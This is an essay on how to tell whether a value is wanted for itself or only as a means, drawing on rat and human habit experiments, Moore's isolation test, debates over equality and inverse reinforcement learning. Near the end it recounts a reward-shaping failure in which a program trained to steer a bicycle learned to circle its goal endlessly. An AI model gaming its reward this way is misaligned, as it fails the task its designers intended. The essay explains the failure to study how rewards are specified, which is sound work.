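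Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. In the test, the rats averse to the earned food pressed the lever less than the others did. They must have known which food the lever produced and pressed less because they no longer wanted it.

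Adams reported in 1982 that whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they have learned to dislike depends on how much training they have had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once pellets had made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often as rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets. Many researchers took this to show that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

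Repetition doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, so faster pressing earned more food. The rats stayed sensitive to the value of the food, and if anything became more sensitive with training. Adams's rats also earned more by pressing more, since each press brought a pellet, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

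It's also unclear what the overtrained rat wants. The usual explanation is that seeing the lever triggers pressing through a learned stimulus-response link, so the rat need not value the food or the pressing. It would then resemble Mill's person who wills from habit what he no longer desires.

### Five failures with people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found the same effect of long training in people, in an experiment with 31 volunteers. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce the effect.

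In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal at a signal to prevent an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Each wrist had its own signal, and some students had two practice trials for each signal while others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shock from one wrist. The students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by an average of 74 per cent and their responses to the other signal by 2 per cent. Longer practice made no significant difference. A second version used loud noises and up to 96 trials for each signal. The people with the most practice adjusted at least as well as those with half as much.

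Two of the other attempts copied Tricomi's method, in which hungry volunteers press keys for two snacks and then eat one of them until they want no more. On average, the groups trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times in New York and 2,100 in Amsterdam, and the groups trained for three days pressed about 8,600 and 11,400 times. In both cities people pressed less for the snack they were tired of, and the longer training didn't weaken this effect. A model in which the extra training made no difference to the effect fitted the data nearly four times as well as one in which it did. The three-day group in Amsterdam more often reported pressing without having to remember to, so an action can come to feel automatic while the person still controls it.

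de Wit and colleagues warn that longer training might have worked. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also suggest that healthy people do acquire habits but can override them when they have time to think.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, tried to study habits in conditions closer to daily life. Volunteers played a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. On the third day for some and the tenth day for others, the warehouse where they kept the gold filled up, so each further visit cost a little and earned nothing. In their statistical model, visits fell by about 88 per cent after the short training, but by 77 and 72 per cent in two groups with the long training. This is some evidence that longer training makes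 people more likely to continue an action that no longer benefits them, though most visits stopped in every group, and a separate score for how far each person adapted showed no difference.

The newest results are mostly negative. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that reversing the rule, so that responding *prevented* the reward, did not reveal habits either. However, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a game that produced inflexible responses within about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another.

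In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one day or three, then told them that one of two outcomes would cost them money. Again, longer training did not make people less flexible. The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the costly outcome as more pleasant, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions. Data from two earlier snack experiments showed a similar pattern, and the volunteers who kept pressing may have wanted the food for later or been bored. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that researchers had mistaken deliberate actions for habits.

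Someone watching Nora could make the same mistake. If she keeps telling the truth after it has stopped earning trust, an observer may call it a habit or an end in itself when she has another purpose he hasn't thought of. These experiments also give little support to the idea that repetition alone can detach an act from its purpose. But a few days of pressing keys for snacks is a poor model of thirty years of honesty, and in most of the experiments the volunteers had plenty of time to notice that the reward was gone.

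### Aversion to harmless violence

The psychologist Fiery Cushman applied the idea of stored values to morality in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). He argued that people judge some acts by their expected outcomes and others by a value attached to the act itself. Most people have learned that when they hit or push someone, they hurt that person and get into trouble. They can then remain averse to hitting and pushing even when they know that the usual harm won't follow.

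In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers, who knew nobody would get hurt, to carry out pretend attacks such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made harmless movements that took as much effort. A planner who cared only about injury would have no reason to object. But the stress need not come from a stored value attached to the act, because people may also dislike what such an act expresses, even in play.

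An aversion of this kind may well explain some of Nora's discomfort when she tells a harmless lie. It doesn't explain why she would plan ahead to be honest, for example by looking for a kind but truthful way to give a friend bad news. The model that Cushman and Adam Morris offered in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) could explain this. In it, a person uses stored values to choose a goal and then plans how to reach it.

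Researchers tested this with a game in which each option usually led to one of two colours. Occasionally an option led instead to a third colour, which every option was equally likely to reach. Players could learn nothing from a reward there about which of the usual colours was better to aim for. But after getting such a reward, they were more likely to aim again for the usual colour they had been aiming for, even when they had to pick a different option to do so. The reward had strengthened the goal they had been pursuing, not just the act of picking a particular option.

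If people choose goals this way outside the laboratory, a means could become something they plan for. Nora might pursue honesty so intelligently and flexibly that any test could distinguish it from a mere habit of truth-telling, even though it became one of her goals because of praise she stopped caring about long ago.

### Points and bonuses

People can also pursue a means too far without long training. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee, Yu and colleagues offered volunteers a choice between a short task that earned 60 points and a slightly longer one that earned 100. Volunteers could exchange 60 points for vanilla ice cream or 100 for pistachio. Most chose the longer task, although most preferred vanilla. When other volunteers chose between the same tasks with no points involved, most took the short one.

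The volunteers knew that the points were useful only for getting ice cream. They probably followed the rule that more points are better, which usually works, without checking whether it worked here. Few of them would have wanted to keep the points afterwards, whereas Mill's miser would keep the coins, so he is closer to wanting a means for itself.

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a closer connection, means-ends fusion. They argue that people enjoy an activity for itself to the extent that they see doing it and reaching its goal as one thing. Fusion is stronger when the activity and the goal often occur together, when they are alike, when the activity serves that goal and few others, and when the goal comes quickly. Woolley and Fishbach tested the effect of timing in five studies in *It's About Time* (2018). People who got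 an early bonus for a task were more interested in the task itself than people who got their bonus later.

This would explain why someone may love cooking, where the meal follows within the hour, and never love paying into a pension. But an activity that has fused with a goal may still depend on it. If a runner can no longer tell running apart from feeling fit, and then stops caring about fitness, running may lose its appeal too. The runner may therefore not have a new end, whereas Allport's banker clearly does, because he still longs for the sea when he no longer needs a sailor's wages.

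### Do strategies harden into values?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that there is a sharp line between means and ends. He compares values with genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, are so important that they hardly ever change. No gene is the purpose of the rest, though a biologist who called these genes "terminal" could correctly predict that other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes are hard to replace because they came early and later genes came to depend on them. Ngo thinks that people likewise start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them, and that these strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. He would describe a person's goals by which ones have power over others and which are easiest to replace.

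One objection is that useful strategies don't always harden into things people want for their own sake. Many people do the same job for decades and never come to love it, although it pays for everything else in their lives. People also sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, with no particular purpose in mind, so hardening isn't the only source of such wants. Ngo could accept both points if he meant only that hardening happens often.

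A second reply is that a means, unlike an end, still depends on beliefs about what it leads to, even when it is hard to replace. Nora's marriage, friendships and work as an accountant may all depend on people believing what she says. She would then find honesty very hard to give up, but she might still be keeping it for the sake of her marriage, friends and job.

Another reply to Ngo compares goals with the staff of a company. The founders hire people, who hire others, and most of them lose their jobs when they stop being useful. Some become hard to dismiss and begin to change what the company does. Sometimes the older goals lose. For example, a man whose job rewards lying may reason that honesty was only ever a means, and start deceiving people for the greater good despite a guilty conscience. His conscience may have made honesty an end for him in childhood. If so, he has lost one of his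 ends, though he would say he had learned what honesty was for.

### A heuristic or a new end?

Suppose Nora learned not to lie because her parents punished her for it. She is now fifty, and her parents are dead. If she answers truthfully without thinking, and wouldn't mind if she had lied, she has a habit and no longer a value. If lying still feels bad to her, she may have a stored evaluation. That evaluation is a heuristic if she would treat the feeling as a false alarm once she understood where it came from, as a volunteer might treat an urge to press the pedal after seeing the experimenter unplug the electrode.

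A new terminal value requires more than that. Allport's mother knows that her son will never support her, so she isn't making the mistake of the people who collected points. Telling her that her care for him brings her nothing could not change her mind. Nora's honesty has probably become an end if she knows that the punishments are over, sees that a particular lie would do no harm, and still thinks that something would be lost if she told it.

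How a value was learned doesn't by itself settle whether it is a means or is wanted for itself. In Cushman and Morris's model, a planner gets the values of her goals from a record of past rewards. A value that began as a shortcut to praise can therefore now be what Nora plans for. Knowing where it came from doesn't tell us what she would do if she found out.

Timing makes this harder to judge. Just after Nora stops caring about praise, owning up still has a stored value of 9.4, so her still wanting to do it is very weak evidence that she values it for itself. It would be better evidence if she still minded lying after telling many harmless lies. But if years of honesty can turn a means into an end, years of lying might reverse the change. If she no longer minds after a hundred harmless lies, she may have had only a heuristic, which experience corrected, or she may have cared about honesty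 for itself until she got used to lying.

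## Can thought experiments show whether a value is terminal?

Finding out whether Nora would still mind lying after a hundred harmless lies would take a long time, and the lies might change her. Philosophers usually use a quicker method called the isolation test, in which they imagine a thing without any of its usual effects and ask whether it still seems worth having. G. E. Moore gave the classic example in 1903, when he applied the test to beauty.

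### Moore's two unseen worlds

Moore was answering the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. In *Hedonism*, Moore asked readers to picture two worlds. One contains whatever they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, arranged so that nothing spoils the whole. The other is a heap of filth. Nobody can ever live in either world, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore thought it would still be better if the beautiful world existed, and that people would have a duty to produce it if they could not achieve a greater good.

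In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. That is compatible with his earlier claim that unseen beauty has some value. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that in his *Ethics* (1912) he implicitly denied that beauty on its own has any value, which contradicts both earlier positions. Moore therefore reached different answers to the same question within ten years. Part of the trouble may be that people can't picture an unseen sunset without enjoying the picture, which brings back the observer Moore wanted to exclude.

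In the strict form of Moore's test, we imagine a universe containing only the thing in question and judge whether that universe would be good. This removes too much for finding terminal values. Princess Diana's dress would never have belonged to Diana if it were alone in a universe, and Nora would have nobody to be honest with. A better version removes the thing's effects but keeps its other relations.

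Moore's own theory gives another reason for caution. He held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts' separate values. Suppose admiring beautiful scenery is worth 3 by itself, whether or not the scenery is real, and unseen scenery is worth 0. Moore could still say that admiring *real* scenery is worth 10, because the combination adds 7. Someone who tested the existence of the scenery in isolation would get 0 and might conclude that it matters only as a means to admiration. But if the scenery weren't real, the whole would be worth 3 instead of 10, even if the admirer had the same experience.

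### Laddering

Another procedure is to keep asking "what is that for?", as Hume did with the man who exercises. Market researchers use a version called laddering, which Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman described in a 1988 paper, *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. An interviewer finds out which feature of a product someone prefers, asks why it matters, and then asks why that answer matters. One woman said she preferred flavoured crisps because they had a strong taste, which made her eat fewer of them. That kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure, which was good for her self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman classed self-esteem as a value and her earlier answers as features and consequences.

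The crisps are a means in this example, but not every step up a ladder goes from a means to an end. In a short conversation in Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), Jordan, who practises the violin a lot, explains that playing expresses emotions that words can't. Jordan expresses those emotions by playing, whereas a better figure is a later result of months of eating less. The violin may therefore be part of what Jordan values for its own sake.

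In *Valuism*, Greenberg and Ace (2023) describe Brian, who thinks he values being married for itself and then realises that what he cares about is loving and being loved, of which marriage is a sign and symbol for him. They present this as mistaking an instrumental value for an intrinsic one. But a sign of love doesn't have to produce love, and Brian sounds more like Langton's Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage without using it as a means.

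Laddering also encourages people to keep looking for a further reason after they have reached a terminal value. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about people who say they cultivate friendship because it makes them more effective. He suspects that they are often deceiving themselves, because the people around them accept only certain values as ends. Greenberg and Ace also describe people who lose an argument with someone better read in philosophy. These people can't give a reason for valuing anything except happiness, so they conclude that they must care about justice or equality only as a means to happiness.

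That inference is backwards, because someone who values justice for itself shouldn't expect to find a further reason. Having no further reason doesn't prove that a value is an end either, as Nora's case showed. People also run out of reasons for condemning acts they have merely learned to dislike, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Laddering is good for listing the effects a person thinks matter. Someone can then imagine those effects removed and see what value is left.

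### The rare rodent

Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, used a thought experiment about biodiversity. People may value biodiversity because it serves human interests, keeps ecosystems stable, adds to scientific knowledge or increases well-being. To set these reasons aside, Gloor imagined a rare species of rodent whose survival makes no difference to anything else.

The case works best when the effects of the extinction are removed one at a time. Suppose someone is sorry to hear that the rodent is dying out. Would she still be sorry if it were no use to people? What if another species could take its place in the ecosystem, and biologists had learned everything they could from it? Finally, suppose the last rodents live out their lives in comfort and simply don't breed, so no animal suffers. If she stops being sorry at one of these steps, her concern probably depended on the effect just removed.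 If she is still sorry after all of them, she may value the species for itself.

She has to remove the effects cumulatively, without putting any back. Suppose she cares about the rodent because it helps the ecosystem and because biologists can learn from it, and either reason would be enough. If she removes only one of these benefits, she will be just as concerned as before. Her concern will then look independent of effects, although it would vanish if she removed both.

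Gloor's rodent case takes less imagination than Moore's worlds. Morrow (2023) points out in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity* that many real species have no direct use to people because they are inedible, remote, very rare or unknown to science. Many are also redundant, because other species could fill the same role in the ecosystem. But Morrow also separates the value of biodiversity (the number and variety of species) from the value of any particular species. Someone who doesn't mind losing one rodent species might still hate to see a million species reduced to a thousand, and a person who mourns the rodent may just like rodents. Gloor's case is therefore a better test of whether people value a species than of whether they value variety.

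A pair of cases can hold one factor fixed and vary the rest. On the University of Virginia's Free Range Podcast, the host asked the environmental philosopher Ronald Sandler whether killing 1,000 common pigeons would be worse than killing the last 1,000 members of a species. Both men thought the second was worse. The number of animals killed is the same, so it can't explain the difference. But the two cases also differ in what future people will be able to see, study or use. In the essay *What is the value of a species?*, a former conservationist calls the possibility of future use option value, since nobody knows in advance which species will turn out to be useful. Option value is a good reason to keep every species, but it is an instrumental one, and a thought experiment meant to test for terminal value can easily leave it in by accident.

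The same writer doubts that people value the diversity of species at all, because many would gladly wipe out mosquitoes that carry disease, and few care about creating new species. One reader replied that people can value variety but value health more. That answers the mosquito example well, but the lack of interest in new species is harder to explain, because someone who valued variety for itself should see some gain in having more of it. The reader thought people underrate this gain. But people may instead value species for their long natural history, which a newly bred species wouldn't have.

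Moore also removed effects one by one to test whether true belief has any value beyond its usefulness. False beliefs usually lead to disappointment, so he imagined someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal, and never finds out. (Robert Nozick's later experience machine has a similar design.) Moore judged this much worse than the same life with real surroundings. He then noticed that the real scenery and people might also be good in themselves, but replied that the mere existence of scenery is worth too little to account for the gap. He was right to check, though his reply depends on having already judged correctly how little unseen scenery is worth.

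### What people report about their own values

Greenberg and Ace turn the isolation test into a question: if something existed but had no other good consequences, would I still value it? Hardly anyone would value the pile of "food" they imagine, which has no nutrition, no pleasant taste or smell and no beauty, and which nobody else wants.

In the talk *Intrinsic Values*, Greenberg (2018) warned that when people test whether they value something for itself, they often fail to rule out all its uses. Someone may imagine a heap of gold coins that he can't spend on a pirate ship or use to become king, and decide that he values the gold for itself, even though he hasn't ruled out melting it down for a statue of himself. Greenberg also distinguished valuing something from enjoying it. Most people like watching kittens play with yarn, but he thinks they don't value it intrinsically, because they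 wouldn't want to spread it over the whole universe. This test is weaker than ruling out uses, since a person could value her marriage for itself without wanting the universe filled with marriages.

For the same talk, Greenberg surveyed people about 60 possible intrinsic values. These are some of the results from his American sample:

| Statement | Share who reported it as an intrinsic value |
|---|---|
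| I feel happy | 74% |
| People I know feel happy | 69% |
| Others love me | 63% |
| People trust me | 62% |
| Humans are kind to each other | 60% |
| Humans have freedom to pursue what they choose | 57% |
| People suffer less | 49% |

Greenberg tried to screen out people who didn't understand the idea, but he still asked his audience to take the figures with "a large grain of salt". The last row supports his warning. About half the sample did not say they value reduced suffering for itself, yet surely few of them would be indifferent to a stranger's pain just because it had no further effects. Some probably misunderstood the question or answered quickly. The figure for trust is also hard to interpret, because most people may want trust for its own sake, or they may struggle to imagine being trusted without also imagining friends, help and work.

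A later version of the test lets people rate each of 92 values from −1, for something they don't value, to 5, for an incredibly important intrinsic value. A rating of 0 means they value it only for what it causes. Greenberg and Ace report that 2,106 people finished the test. Asking more people reduces chance errors, but not errors that most of them share.

### Is equality valued for itself?

Equality is a good case for these methods because philosophers have worked out its effects in unusual detail. On the economic side, *On the Edge* (Lawsky 2019) describes the usual assumption in tax scholarship that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of her income. If one person has £10,000 and another has £90,000, they have 100 and 300 units of well-being, or 400 in total. If they shared the £100,000 equally, they would have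 about 224 each, or 447 in total. Someone who cared only about total well-being would therefore want to divide the money equally, as long as doing so didn't reduce the total amount of money.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are often really objecting to poverty. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he argued that what matters is whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same. He noted that people are rarely troubled by the gap between the well-off and the very rich. He also imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If they share equally, each gets four units and all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would keep those eight alive.

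Frankfurt imagines ten people with enough resources to keep only eight alive, so that an equal division would kill them all. The example shows that equality can be disastrous, but not that it has no value, because saving eight lives would outweigh a great deal. His remark that we aren't troubled by inequality between the rich and the well-off is better evidence. In that case there is a gap but no poverty, and much of the objection to inequality seems to disappear.

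Some of the objection to inequality may remain even if nobody is poor. T. M. Scanlon's 1996 lecture, *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality*, lists several other reasons for objecting. Large differences can mark some people as inferior, give the rich too much power over others, and make competition unfair because people start from different places. For example, a billionaire who buys newspapers is a problem even in a country without poverty. These objections are about inequality, but they concern its effects on people's relations with each other.

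In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit described a case that removes nearly all of this at once. He imagined a world whose two halves don't know about each other. In one version, people in one half are at a level of 100 and people in the other half are at 200. In another, everyone is at 145. Nobody can envy, look down on or dominate anyone in the other half. The numbers measure well-being, not money, so the declining value of money doesn't matter either. The unequal version has the higher average, 150, so someone who prefers the equal one must be giving weight to how well-being is distributed.

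This still isn't enough to show that she values equality. She might instead hold what Parfit called the priority view, that benefits matter more the worse off people are. He compared it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because others are lower down. Similarly, someone who holds the priority view wants to help the people at 100 because 100 is low, and would want to help them just as much if the people at 200 didn't exist.

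### Levelling down

To separate equality from priority, Parfit supposed that the better-off suffer a misfortune that leaves them as badly off as everyone else. In the divided world, the people at 200 would fall to 100 and nobody would gain. Someone who holds the priority view sees only a loss, but anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the change is an improvement in one respect, because the inequality has gone. Many people can't see any respect in which it is better, and this is the levelling-down objection.

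Larry Temkin, who defends equality as a value, accepts the consequence. He thinks a world in which only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world in which everyone is. But he also thinks equality isn't all that matters, so he doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted. This reply works against anyone who rejects levelling down as a *policy* and infers that equality has no value. That inference makes the same mistake as concluding from the black hole that Yudkowsky didn't value his sister's life for itself.

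Temkin also argues that the levelling-down objection depends on the principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He rejects this principle because he thinks it is bad if wicked people fare better than saints, even if no one would gain from changing it. Moore's beautiful world is another counterexample for anyone who accepts his first verdict, since it is better for nobody. Some people will find the principle more convincing than either example, but they then need to defend it with more than their reaction to levelling down.

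Another reply defends a narrower claim. In 2001, Andrew Mason suggested that equality might be valuable only when it benefits someone. It would then be a conditional terminal value, like the frying pan that people prize for itself as long as it is useful. Levelling down benefits no one, so the person would see nothing good in it. She could still prefer equality for its own sake when the worst-off gained from it.

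A person who sees nothing good in levelling down probably doesn't value equality for itself in every circumstance. A person who does see something good in it should check that she is still thinking of the divided world. In an ordinary country, making the rich poorer would also reduce their power, and the thought experiment is meant to exclude that effect.

### Counting well-being twice

Psychologists have found a reason to doubt what people say about cases like Parfit's. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) asked people to judge how desirable different distributions of money or life expectancy were. As expected, changes at the top of the scale affected their judgments less than changes at the bottom. The participants also rated how good each outcome would be for an individual. They then judged the distributions again, with the outcomes described by those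 ratings instead of by dollars or years.

The ratings already reflected the fact that an extra dollar or year is worth less to someone who has plenty. But the participants discounted high ratings about as much as they had discounted money and years. In one experiment with gambles, they were also averse to risking well-being, as people are to risking money. Greene and Baron concluded that people were overextending a reasonable heuristic, and that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarian distributions.

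If a person's well-being is the square root of their money in pounds, two people with £10,000 and £90,000 have 100 and 300 units of well-being, and two people with £40,000 each have 200 and 200. The total is 400 either way. Someone who takes the square root again, as if units of well-being were pounds, gets 10 + 17.32 = 27.32 for the unequal pair and 14.14 + 14.14 = 28.28 for the equal pair. She therefore prefers the equal pair and may say that she values equality for itself, although she has only applied a rule about money to well-being.

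Greenberg's thought experiment about equality is open to the same mistake. In one of his worlds, one person has 30 units of happiness and two people have none. In the other, the three share 29.9 units equally. His audience disagreed about which was better, and those who chose the equal world may have been thinking of happiness as a kind of income.

Greene and Baron's results have other possible explanations. A person who holds the priority view thinks a unit of well-being *does* matter less when it goes to someone better off, so she would give the same answers deliberately. Calling her answers an error assumes her view is wrong. People may also misjudge the numbers. *Assessing “Economic Value”*, in *Psychological Science*, describes three studies in which people's valuations of money seemed to depend on how precisely they translate written numbers into a sense of size. If 90 and 100 feel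 closer together than 10 and 20, people may give less weight to differences near the top of any scale.

Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017) that people object to unfairness rather than inequality itself. They pointed out that Americans describe an ideal distribution of wealth in which the richest fifth has about three times as much as the poorest fifth. In many laboratory studies, people split a reward that nobody has earned, so the equal division is also the fair one and the results can't show whether people want equality or fairness.

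Experiments by Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson separated a dislike of inequality from a dislike of favouritism. Children aged six to eight had to share five erasers between two boys who had both tidied their room. They usually threw the fifth eraser away, a small case of levelling down. If one boy had done more work, they gave him the extra eraser. In other studies, children accepted an unequal result when a spinner had given both sides the same chance. So the children who threw away the eraser were probably trying to avoid favouritism.

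This is good evidence that fairness explains much of what looks like a love of equality, but weaker evidence that it explains all of it. A child might think that the boy who worked harder should get more and still regret that the other boy ends up with less. The experiments also don't show whether people want fairness for its own sake or because unfair treatment starts quarrels.

### When a heuristic survives the test

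If someone still prefers the equal version of Parfit's divided world after thinking about all this, equality may be one of her terminal values, but the preference doesn't prove it. She learned to dislike inequality in a world where it usually comes with poverty, contempt and abuse of power. If she has a stored evaluation of inequality, it may persist even when she hears that the two halves never meet. A heuristic saves people from working out consequences, so we shouldn't expect it to disappear when a thought experiment changes the consequences. The volunteers who fired a fake gun into an experimenter's face knew that it was harmless, and their bodies still reacted.

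People may also not fully believe the story. Suppose Nora values honesty only for the trust it brings, which is worth 10 to her. A friend asks her to imagine a lie that nobody will ever discover. She agrees, but part of her still gives discovery a probability of 0.2. The lie then seems to carry an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and her friend may mistake this loss for a sign that she values honesty terminally.

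Changing the stakes can help detect this. If the trust at risk were worth 100, the same doubt would lead Nora to expect a loss of 20 from lying. If her objection grows with the stakes, she probably hasn't accepted that the lie is undetectable. Disbelief is a poor explanation if her objection stays the same, but a stored evaluation of lying might stay the same too, so we can't use this check to tell a heuristic from an end.

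A reaction that survives the test will always be weak evidence that a value is terminal when heuristics often survive too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks Nora's honesty is equally likely to be terminal or a heuristic. He expects 90 per cent of people with the terminal value to go on objecting to the harmless lie, and 60 per cent of people with only the heuristic. His credence that her honesty is terminal should rise from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6 if she goes on objecting, and fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2 if she stops.

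With these figures, a reaction that vanishes is stronger evidence, but only if people understand the case. Someone who hears that a rodent is "inconsequential" may take the word to mean unimportant, in which case her lack of concern only repeats the description. Someone asked about levelling down may be so struck by the losses that she never considers whether the result is better in any way. A person who values honesty as part of friendship may see no value in a truthful remark between two strangers in an otherwise empty universe. If misunderstandings like these reduced the 90 per cent to 60, Nora's answer would give the observer no evidence either way.

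Small changes that shouldn't matter may be more revealing. Nora might hate telling a harmless lie to someone's face but feel nothing when she ticks a false box on a form, even though she knows both deceive the same person about the same thing. If she can't think of any difference that she cares about, she is probably reacting to how much each case looks like the situations in which she learned not to lie. If she minds both equally, that is some evidence that she cares about deception itself, though a heuristic she has practised for thirty years may have spread to forms.

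## Can choices show whether a value is terminal?

Thought experiments depend on what people can imagine and what they report. An observer could instead watch what people choose. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a woman called Alice who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may prefer the taste of ice cream but eat vegetables because she thinks they are good for her. Anyone who cooks for Alice needs to know which is true, because they should make vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

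Some invented numbers show why her choice doesn't settle the matter:

| Why Alice chooses vegetables | Worth of vegetables | Worth of ice cream | Lead of vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 6 for taste | 2 for taste | 4 |
| Health | 2 for taste + 8 for health = 10 | 6 for taste | 4 |

Someone who watched Alice choose at a thousand lunches would learn that she prefers vegetables to ice cream. If she occasionally took ice cream, the observer might also work out that vegetables lead by 4. But no number of lunches would show where the 4 came from, because two explanations for it predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

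The two explanations start to predict different choices when circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about government policy in 1976. People adapt their decisions to their circumstances, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do under a new policy unless we know what they want.

### Moving value from the end to the means

Research on machine learning shows the extent of the problem. There, a reward is a number for how good a step is in itself, so rewards correspond to a person's terminal values. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1.

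Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to the rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. They found that we can give every situation s any number we like, called its potential Φ(s), and then add this to the reward for each step from s to the next situation s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that good health tomorrow is worth 10 to Alice, that vegetables are worth nothing to her in themselves, and that γ is 0.9. Eating vegetables is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her, all of it because of her health. Now give the situation "has just eaten vegetables" a potential of 10 and every other situation a potential of 0. With the extra term, her rewards are:

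- eating the vegetables: 0 + (0.9 × 10 − 0) = 9
- being healthy the next day: 10 + (0.9 × 0 − 10) = 0

All the value has moved from her health to the vegetables, and she has just as much reason to eat them as before. As long as vegetables always make her healthy, someone who loves vegetables and doesn't care about her own health would have the same rewards.

The same thing happens over any number of steps. Alice gives back the potential she gained by entering a situation when she leaves it. When we add up the extra terms with discounting, they cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the situation she started in. That amount is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't change how her plans rank.

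Suppose the vegetables don't work, and Alice wakes up no healthier. The extra term still subtracts 10 the next day, which counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 at lunchtime. This cancels the 9 she got at lunch, so eating the vegetables was worth 0, just as it would be for anyone who wanted only health. A woman who loved the taste would keep her 9 whether or not she woke up healthy. So changing the consequences can distinguish a taste for vegetables from a wish for health. It can't show whether Alice enjoys her good health in advance, over lunch, or only when it comes, but that doesn't change what she wants.

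Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the setting, any other kind of addition may change the best behaviour. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change it.) They traced some well-known failures in training machines to additions of the wrong kind. In one case that Marklund and colleagues recount, researchers rewarded a program for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal for ever. If a rider earns 1 for each metre towards the goal and loses nothing for riding away, going 10 metres out and 10 metres back earns 10 every time. With a potential, the rider would lose 10 on the way out, so, ignoring discounting, the round trip would earn nothing.

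### What a second setting adds

Suppose a doctor gives Alice a tablet that provides all the health benefits of vegetables, whatever she eats. If she chose vegetables for their taste, they are still worth 4 more than ice cream. If she chose them for health, she now gets the health value of 8 whichever she eats, so vegetables are worth 10, ice cream is worth 14, and she should switch. The tablet serves the same purpose as outcome devaluation, but it makes the means unnecessary rather than the end worthless.

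A change in patience can also reveal the difference. Suppose the 8 for health is a benefit worth 10 that comes later, and Alice counts later benefits at 0.8 of their worth. If she became less patient and counted them at 0.3, vegetables would be worth 2 + 3 = 5 to her, and she would choose ice cream, which is worth 6. Someone who ate vegetables for the taste would keep eating them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what an observer can learn in general. They assumed an agent who usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, and picks it less often the worse it is. They also assumed a very well-informed observer. He knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation, what each action is likely to lead to, how random the agent's choices are, and how much the agent discounts the future. He still can't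 work out the rewards, because for *any* function v that he cares to make up, these rewards fit everything he has seen:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over all situations s′

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, π(a|s) is how often the agent takes that action there, λ measures the randomness, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. v gives the total worth of each situation, including everything the agent expects to follow. The observer could claim that tomorrow is worth a great deal to Alice and lunch hardly anything, or the reverse, and adjust the rewards to match.

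Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 5 situations and 4 possible actions in each, there are 20 rewards to find. The action frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so each situation provides only 3 independent facts, or 15 in all. That leaves 5 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

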